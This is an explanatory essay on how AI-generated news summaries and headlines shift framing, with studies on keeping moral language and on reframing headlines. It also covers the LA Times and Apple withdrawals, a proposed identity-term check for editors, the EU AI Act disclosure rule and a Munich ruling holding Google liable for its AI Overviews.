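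An intention is easiest to find when a company deliberately tunes the tone of its summaries. The company can't justify a tone that keeps anxious people tapping by pointing out that every summary must have some tone. The encyclopedia entry answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but one uses the crowd as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door. The unavoidable bumps don't excuse the push. A developer who makes the tone calmer so that readers can follow the argument has a much better defence, provided the summaries still report what there was to be angry about.

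## What reduces unwanted changes of framing, and at what cost?

Several methods reduce particular changes of framing, but which changes are unwanted depends on what the summary is for. A summary can keep the source's frame, neutralize it or show several frames together, and a method that helps with one of these aims often works against another. The methods researchers have tested have modest effects. European law now requires labels on some AI-written news, but readers learn little about framing from a label.

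### Choosing a target

Suppose a columnist writes that the council "has abandoned 120 people in midwinter" by closing the Mill Street shelter. A one-sentence summary could aim at any of these targets:

| Target | Summary | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the frame | "The council has abandoned 120 people in midwinter, a columnist argues" | Spreads the columnist's judgement, fair or not |
| Neutralize the frame | "The council has voted to close a shelter with 120 residents" | Hides that the column is a criticism |
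| Show several frames | "A columnist calls the closure an abandonment, but neighbours had complained for two years" | Takes more space, and may need facts from outside the column |

No system can preserve the source's frame, stay neutral and show several frames in one summary. To be neutral, a summary has to drop the columnist's accusation, but then it no longer preserves the column's frame. If the column never mentions the neighbours, a system that shows several frames has to find their view elsewhere, and the reader no longer gets a summary of the page they opened. A company could offer a button for each target, but it would still have to choose a default, which many readers would probably never change.

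The conflict between keeping and removing slant is mild for a plain news report, which has little slant. It is strongest for opinion pieces and for reports that make a well-founded judgement. It might be sensible for browsers to keep an article's frame and make clear whose it is, and for chatbots that draw on many sources to show several frames.

### Keeping the journalist's judgements

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* tested ways to keep morally charged words in summaries. In its example, NGOs strongly condemn a US climate plan, and a neutral summary reads "The NGOs criticized the US plan". This summary is accurate, but readers can't tell from it how strongly the NGOs condemned the plan.

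The researchers used 400 news articles in which people had already marked the morally charged words. They set aside 60 for testing and asked three models for summaries of up to 200 words, using five methods:

- **Plain:** the prompt just asked for a summary.
- **Direct:** the prompt also asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing.
- **Model's list:** the model first listed the charged words itself, then tried to keep them.
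- **Classifier's list:** a smaller model, trained on the human markings, supplied the list.
- **Human list:** the prompt included the words that people had marked.

The results below are for Llama-3-70B, the model that the researchers chose for the human ratings:

| Method | Charged words kept | Crowd rating (1–5) | Expert rating (1–5) | Expert comments reporting added moral framing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
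| Plain | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 2.6% |
| Direct | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 14.3% |
| Model's list | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 23.4% |
| Classifier's list | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2.4% |
| Human list | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 16.7% |

Both groups of raters gave the highest scores to summaries whose prompt included the classifier's list. Crowd workers, who rated how well each summary preserved the passages they had found morally framed, scored these summaries only a quarter of a point higher than those from a plain prompt. Eight media and communication experts scored them more than a point higher, but read only 24 of the articles. Including a list in the prompt barely changed automatic measures of summary quality.

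The last column shows a possible drawback of trying to preserve moral language, which is that the model sometimes adds its own to a neutral passage. The percentages are shares of the reasons experts gave for rating two summaries differently, and they imply only 36 to 49 reasons per method. So 2.4% is one reason and 23.4% is eleven, which is enough to take the risk seriously but not to rank the methods by it.

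The lists also led the models to quote more, with an average of 3.3 to 4.0 quotations per summary compared with 1.2 in plain summaries. Quoting preserves a frame well because it keeps the strong word and shows who said it.

However, the method keeps unfair words as readily as fair ones. The researchers warn that it could reinforce stereotypes, and suggest offering a neutral summary alongside the framed one. It also works only on words, so it can't restore a fact the model left out or moved to the end.

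An earlier system tried to preserve political stance. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P3SUM*, used a diffusion model, which starts with random noise in place of a summary and refines the whole text in repeated steps. At each step, a classifier judges whether the draft leans left, centre or right, and the system pushes the draft towards the article's own label. In simplified form, the push is

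*S*′ = *S* + λ ∇*f*(*y* | *S*)

where *S* is the draft in numerical form, *y* is the article's label, *f* is the classifier's score for that label, and λ sets the strength of the push. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change that raises the score fastest.

On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 55.3% of P3SUM's summaries kept the article's stance, compared with 48.7% for the best competing system. (The 13.7% in the abstract is this gap in relative terms.) On two other collections, P3SUM led by less than two percentage points. Its summaries also shared fewer words with human-written summaries than the best competing system's did, which researchers usually count as a loss of quality.

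It may not be a loss here, because the classifier also found a different stance from the article in 57% of the human-written summaries for CNN and the Daily Mail and 61% of those for the BBC. Either people change the stance as often as models do, or the classifier is unreliable on short texts. The second seems likely, since by its labels 38% of the BBC summaries moved all the way from left to right. Some of P3SUM's gain may therefore come from wording changes that affect the classifier's label but that no reader would notice.

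In tests by Liu and colleagues, simply telling a model to preserve the stance raised the success rate in only eight of 18 comparisons. The models they tested are now old, though, and some were never trained to follow instructions.

### Rewriting headlines for the other side

Neutralizing a headline might help people trust news from outlets they usually dismiss. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this with ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. From a set of 20, they had picked the ten that conservatives trusted least. Each participant saw every headline with its short description, in either its original version or one rewritten by OpenAI's o3-mini, chosen at random.

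In the first experiment, with 176 Republicans, the model could only swap emotive words for milder ones. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". In the second, with 176 Republicans and 172 Democrats, the model could restructure the sentence, and it described the policy as "viewed as permitting discrimination".

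Feroz and Kunst also gave each experiment to simulated readers. For each simulated reader, they told a language model to answer as a person with the age, gender, race, attitudes and party of a real participant. The table gives the change in average rating, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Rating | Word swaps, conservatives | Word swaps, simulated conservatives | Reframing, conservatives | Reframing, simulated conservatives | Reframing, liberals |
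| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 | +0.16 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 | +0.03 |
| Open to considering the view | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| Biased against own side | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 | +0.03 |

(Three of the human figures for reframing come from a joint analysis with the simulated readers: openness for both groups, and "tells the whole story" for liberals.)

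Word swaps had no statistically significant effect on real readers. The 95% confidence interval for trust ran from −0.07 to 0.17, so the experiment could have missed a tiny effect, but not one as large as that of reframing. Reframing improved all four ratings among conservatives. Liberals didn't rate the channel lower for it, and they trusted the reframed headlines slightly more.

The second experiment probably did not test neutral wording. The prompt asked for a version that "aligns with a conservative communication style", so the results show that conservatives put more trust in a liberal headline when it is adapted for them. A headline written to suit neither side might do better or worse. The phrase "viewed as" also has a drawback, because it turns the columnist's own claim into the opinion of unnamed people.

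Reframing may also change the facts. When other conservatives compared each original with its reframed version, they reported a change in the factual claims in 38.1% of their judgements. For word swaps, the share was 24.0%, perhaps because some people regard "attack" and "criticism" as different claims. The 14-point difference is therefore a better estimate of reframing's effect than the full 38.1%, although different people rated the two sets. The gains in trust remained after the researchers adjusted for how similar in meaning the two versions were.

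More trust in a headline is good only if the headline is trustworthy. Feroz and Kunst point out that the same method could make false headlines more believable, and they recommend using it only on content that someone has already checked. They didn't test whole articles, or headlines from conservative outlets on liberal readers. Since they started with the least trusted headlines, milder headlines would probably gain less trust.

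All six OpenAI models that the researchers used to simulate readers predicted that word swaps would work, so a newsroom that relied on them would have adopted an ineffective change. Three of the models also predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. Newer models were no more accurate, and GPT-5 overestimated the benefits of reframing more than any other model did on three of the four ratings.

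A newsroom could instead train a model on its own summaries. In Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark, systems fine-tuned on human-written summaries interpreted events less often. But a model trained on one newspaper's archive will also learn that newspaper's habits, including any bad ones.

### Adding other views, and two withdrawals

Framing experiments on welfare spending found that people who hear competing frames tend to choose the side that fits their own principles. That is a good reason to show several frames, but the Los Angeles Times had trouble doing so with AI. In March 2025, it introduced Insights, a feature that labelled the political lean of opinion pieces and listed differing views. The newspaper's journalists did not write or edit this text.

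One of the pieces was a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, California, where voters had removed Klansmen from the city council a century earlier. The generated text added that some local accounts presented the Klan of the 1920s as a product of white Protestant culture responding to social change rather than a movement driven by hate. After readers and journalists objected, the newspaper removed the text from the column but kept the feature on other articles.

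Arellano said the software had got this right, because local people had long played down the Klan. If so, the main fault was the framing. A description of how people had excused the Klan looks like a defence of it when it appears in a list of differing views. A fact-checker could have approved the text, but an editor who read it below the column would probably have stopped it. A feature that has to supply another view for every column will do so even where no serious disagreement exists.

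Apple withdrew its news summaries in January 2025 after plain factual errors. In December 2024, an alert under the BBC's name falsely said that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple kept the summaries for other apps but put them in italics.

Turning off a summary feature prevents all the framing changes it would cause, but readers also lose its accurate summaries. Companies are much more likely to turn a feature off after an error that can be proved with one screenshot. AI Forensics found that Apple's summaries named ethnic groups unevenly, but this pattern is visible only across many texts, so it is unlikely to cause the same kind of outcry.

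### A check on identity terms

An editor could check a model's headline for added or missing identity terms before publishing it. The method proposed below combines a simple comparison with the relevance test in the press codes. No published study appears to have tested it.

1. List every identity term in the article, the original headline and the model's draft, and note whom each term describes.
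2. Delete any term in the draft that the article doesn't support.
3. For each remaining term in the draft, imagine the same story about a different group. If nothing important would change, remove the term.
4. For each term that the draft leaves out, ask whether the group's identity explains what happened. If it does, put the term back.
5. If the headline repeats a rumour about the group, make sure that it also includes the correction.

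As an illustration, take the invented headline about Mill Street:

| Text | Identity terms |
| --- | --- |
| Full article | "Venezuelan migrants", describing most of the residents |
| Original headline: "Council votes 5–4 to close Mill Street shelter" | None |
| Model's draft: "Council votes to close Venezuelan migrant shelter after complaints" | "Venezuelan migrant", describing the shelter |

The comparison shows a small error in the draft. According to the article, most of the shelter's residents are Venezuelan migrants, but the draft makes it sound as if the shelter exists for them.

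Whether the word "migrant" is relevant depends on what the neighbours complained about. If they complained about noise, the council might also have closed a noisy shelter for students, and the headline should read "Council votes to close Mill Street shelter after noise complaints". If they objected to living next to migrants, the fact that the shelter's residents were migrants helps explain the vote, and "Council votes to close shelter after neighbours object to migrants" would be fair. If the article doesn't say what the complaints were about, the editor should leave the word out and ask the reporter.

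Software can do most of the listing, though a keyword search will miss indirect references such as a surname or "the men from the mosque". A person has to judge relevance, which takes time the newsroom may have hoped to save. The editor should also keep a record of the results, because headlines that each pass the check can still show a pattern of selective naming when taken together.

### The European Union's disclosure rule

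Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of these transparency duties.

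In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines with an example very close to Mill Street: an AI-generated summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision. Applied to the shelter vote, the guidelines give these results:

| Text about the vote | Disclosure required? |
| --- | --- |
| A newspaper posts a model's summary that nobody has reviewed | Yes |
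| An editor reviews the substance, and the publisher takes responsibility | No |
| An editor only corrects the spelling | Yes |
| A model rewrites the summary after the editor has approved it | Yes |
| A chatbot writes a news summary that only the user who asked for it can see | No |

By the same reasoning, a browser summary that only one person sees probably falls outside this duty. Other parts of Article 50 still require companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and to put machine-readable marks in generated content. For systems already on the market, the deadline for adding these marks was 2 December 2026.

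Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Paul, Weiss says that the guidelines are not binding and that Article 50 doesn't restrict what anyone may use AI for.

The exception for reviewed text may reduce changes of framing more than the label does, because it gives publishers a reason to have someone read the summary carefully. But the European Commission sets fact-checking as the minimum for a review and doesn't ask reviewers to compare the summary's framing with the article's. An editor could confirm every fact in a summary, miss that it gives complaints as the main reason when the article gives cost, and publish it without a label.

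### Google's liability in Munich

A German court has held a company responsible for what its AI wrote, which goes further than requiring disclosure. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two connected publishing companies in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). The overviews had associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently by mixing them up with other firms. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

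Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The judges replied that an overview evaluates and rewords its sources, and so makes new statements of its own (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the falsehood was "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability was not. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google said in June that it would appeal.

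The decision partly fills a gap in the press codes, which don't bind the companies that rewrite a newspaper's words. But it would rarely help with framing. According to an editorial headnote to the judgment of LG München I, the liability covers false factual claims and unlawful opinions about companies. An accurate summary that calls Mill Street a "Venezuelan migrant shelter" makes no false claim and expresses no unlawful opinion about a company.

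Liability could even increase one kind of unwanted framing change. A company that risks a penalty for a false accusation has a reason to make its summaries vaguer about all accusations, including true ones. It is not known whether Google has done this.

### What a label says about framing

The overviews in the Munich case were already labeled "Übersicht mit KI" ("AI overview"). Google argued that people know not to trust AI-generated information blindly, but the court found that readers had no warning that the content might be unreliable. If a label does little to alert readers to false statements, it is even less likely to alert them to changes in framing.

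Readers who see the label "AI-generated summary" can tell that a model may have changed the frame, but not whether it did or in which direction. The same label could appear above a text that blames the closure on the neighbours' complaints or one that blames it on the budget. In the experiments on policy messages, such labels didn't make the text less persuasive. Leaving out the label can also mislead readers, if they assume that a journalist chose the emphasis when an editor only approved a model's draft.

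A more useful notice would give the summary's intended framing and the original headline. Under a neutral summary of the Mill Street column, it could read: "AI summary in neutral wording. Original headline: 'Council abandons 120 people in midwinter'." Readers could then see that the column was a criticism and that the summary had toned it down. The notice would need an extra line or two, which may not fit in a phone alert, and it wouldn't reveal facts that the summary had left out. No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers would notice the difference or care about it.
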